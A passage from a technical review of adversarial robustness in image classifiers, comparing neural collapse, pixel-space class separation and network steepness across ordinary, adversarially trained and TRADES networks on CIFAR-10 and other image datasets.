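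In the early layers of the ordinary networks, by contrast, clean and altered images showed about the same degree of collapse. When Su and colleagues assigned each altered image to the nearest class average in an early layer, about 40% of the labels were right, on both training and test images, although the full network got almost none right. This supports the premise of deep kNN that an adversarial example still resembles its true class in the early layers. But it is weak evidence of robustness, because the attack targeted only the network's output.

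### Collapse in robust networks

Su and colleagues then trained the same architectures adversarially until the networks classified every altered training image correctly. The last layer collapsed again, this time for both clean and altered images, and the two sets of class averages coincided, though the altered images remained somewhat more spread out. Networks trained with smaller perturbation limits gave results between these and those of ordinary training.

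The robust network keeps an image near its class average even when an attacker alters the pixels. This seems to be a good argument for separation, but two other results weaken it.

TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, also produced robust networks, but they did not collapse. Their measures of collapse were about ten times as far from zero as those of adversarially trained networks, and their class averages never became evenly spaced. Su and colleagues conclude that collapse isn't necessary for robustness. It isn't sufficient either, since the ordinary networks collapsed and had no robustness. The failure of the Max-Mahalanobis network under AutoAttack had already suggested this. *3D-ANC* (2025) nevertheless proposes evenly spaced class centres again, to make networks that recognise three-dimensional objects more robust.

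This arrangement also held only for training images. On altered test images, the adversarially trained networks had a robust accuracy below 40% and showed no such structure. On test images overall, they were even further from collapse than ordinary networks. The paper's robust nearest-average classifier thus depends heavily on images the network had already fitted.

The results for inner layers are closer to what Frosst and colleagues would expect. NC1 fell from layer to layer in both kinds of network, but more slowly in the adversarially trained ones. This suggests that their middle layers cluster each class less tightly than those of ordinary networks. These results are better evidence than the MNIST table because NC1 doesn't depend on the scale of the features, and because they come from larger networks and from photographs. They still don't establish that robust networks mix their classes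 in the middle layers, because a class with several separate clusters would also have a high NC1.

### How far apart the classes are in the pixels

Whether a network needs to stretch distances to separate the classes depends on how far apart the classes are to begin with. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yao-Yuan Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured this by finding, for every training image, the closest training image of a different class in $\ell_\infty$ distance. (This is not the Yang who added a robustness penalty to LMNN.) They then repeated the search with randomly assigned labels. They left out a handful of duplicates with conflicting labels and very noisy images from SVHN and Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of the ImageNet classes into nine.

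| | Attack limit in their tests | Closest pair of different classes | The same, random labels | Average distance to the closest different-class image | The same, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.231 | 0.990 | 0.902 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.125 | 0.479 | 0.476 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.012 | 0.264 | 0.259 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.000 | 0.492 | 0.485 |

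Even the closest images of different classes are more than twice the attack limit apart, so an attacker can't turn two of them into the same image. On MNIST this is true even at the more common limit of 0.3.

Yang and colleagues prove that if images of different classes are always at least $2r$ apart, some classifier is both accurate and robust to changes smaller than $r$. This classifier gives an input the class of the nearest image among all possible images. An unaltered image is at distance 0 from its own class and at least $2r$ from every other. After a change smaller than $r$, it is still less than $r$ from its own class and more than $r$ from the others, so its label stays correct.

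This is a 1-nearest-neighbour classifier that stores every possible image of each class. A real one stores only a sample, so a new image is never at distance 0 from its own class. The random-label columns show how much this difference matters. With random labels, about 90% of the other images count as a different class, including most of those that really share the image's class. If images of the same true class were usually much closer than other images, the average distance would drop sharply. On CIFAR-10 it drops only from 0.479 to 0.476, so the images are far apart but don't cluster by class, at least in this distance. The minimum falls much further, probably because near-duplicates normally share a label and random labelling usually gives them different ones.

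The CIFAR-10 distances also show how steep a collapsed network must be. In the experiments of Su and colleagues, a change of 0.031 per pixel moved an image's features roughly from one class average to another. The closest image of another class is on average 0.479 away, so if the features changed evenly on the way there, a change of 0.031 would cover only 6.5% of the distance. In the directions that the attack finds, the features therefore change about fifteen times as fast as they need to.

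Yang and colleagues estimated a network's steepness by searching, within the attack limit, for the pixel change that moves the network's outputs furthest relative to the size of the change. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results under ten steps of PGD at a limit of 0.031. Gradient regularisation penalises large gradients but does not train on adversarial examples.

| Training | Clean test accuracy | Robust accuracy, training images | Robust accuracy, test images | Steepness |
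|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 426 |
| Gradient regularisation | 80.7% | 25.3% | 21.3% | 28.5 |
| Adversarial training | 83.5% | 93.5% | 43.5% | 26.2 |
| TRADES | 84.5% | 91.2% | 48.6% | 13.1 |

TRADES, which didn't produce collapse in the other experiments, gives the least steep and most robust network here. Steepness distinguishes ordinary networks from robust ones far better than collapse does, but it doesn't fully explain robustness. Gradient regularisation makes the network almost as shallow in slope as adversarial training does, but only half as robust. The margin between the classes also matters, as the bound $m/(2L)$ shows.

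The largest gap in the table is between training and test images. Adversarial training reached 93.5% robust accuracy on training images but only 43.5% on test images. Adding dropout, which switches off random units during training, raised the robust test accuracy of TRADES from 48.6% to 52.3% but did not help adversarial training. When Yang and colleagues also trained a network on the test images, it reached 99.99% robust accuracy on them. This shows that a standard network can represent a robust classifier for these images, and that the difficulty is in learning it from the training set alone.

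Separation in pixel space doesn't guarantee that a robust classifier can be learned. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) constructs a family of problems that each have a perfectly robust classifier. A simple algorithm always finds a perfectly accurate classifier, but every learning algorithm averages below 51% robust accuracy across the family. In each problem, an attacker can flip the one input coordinate that easily reveals the class. The other coordinates are safe from the attacker, but the rule connecting them to the class varies between problems and is too complicated to learn from examples. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) proves a milder result for linear classifiers. Even when the classes are well separated, the number of examples needed for robustness can grow with the input dimension, while the number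 needed for accuracy does not.

Outside image collections, the separation may also be too small to be useful. *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation* (2021) examined thirteen data sets. In eleven of them, the classes were separate after removing at most 17% of the examples, but the safe distance $r$ could be as small as 0.00001.

### Different layers, scales and goals

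The best evidence for mixing comes from the early and middle layers. The classes stay mixed there in an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, and robust networks seem to cluster them less tightly than usual. The best evidence for separation comes from the end of the network, where adversarial training keeps even altered training images close to their class average. These findings are compatible, and the CIFAR-10 pixel distances suggest why they might occur together. A network whose features must change little when the input changes slightly can't quickly magnify the small differences that distinguish the classes. It has to separate the classes gradually by discarding differences that don't matter, so its early layers would remain about as mixed as the pixels.

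If this explanation is right, mixing in the early layers is a side effect of low sensitivity, and rewarding a network for mixing won't necessarily make it less sensitive. Frosst and colleagues could have checked this by measuring the sensitivity of networks trained with their bonus. But the explanation is only a guess, and the case for mixing doesn't depend entirely on reducing sensitivity. They wanted the hidden layers to reveal unusual inputs, and a layer can help with that without making the label harder to change.

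Some of the apparent conflict also comes from scale. At the fixed temperature used in the MNIST table, a layer can look almost completely mixed even if its neighbour vote is accurate, so measurements at low temperatures are more relevant to a defence based on that vote.

The two positions do conflict over the last hidden layer. The formula of Frosst and colleagues rewards mixing in that layer too, although their introduction exempts it. Their own robust MNIST network and the adversarially trained networks of Su and colleagues both separate the classes there, so the evidence favours the introduction over the formula. TRADES shows that the separation needn't be tight.

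The evidence doesn't show whether training should mix or separate the classes in the middle layers, where ASK's neighbour vote was most robust. Adversarial training leaves these layers less collapsed than ordinary training does, yet the ASK loss improves the vote by pulling altered images towards their own class. These results may be compatible if a class can form several clusters, each surrounded by other classes, and small pixel changes don't move images out of their cluster. Neither NC1 nor a soft loss at a temperature of 100 could detect such an arrangement. A soft loss minimised over temperature might detect it if measured on altered test images in ordinary, robust and deliberately mixed networks.
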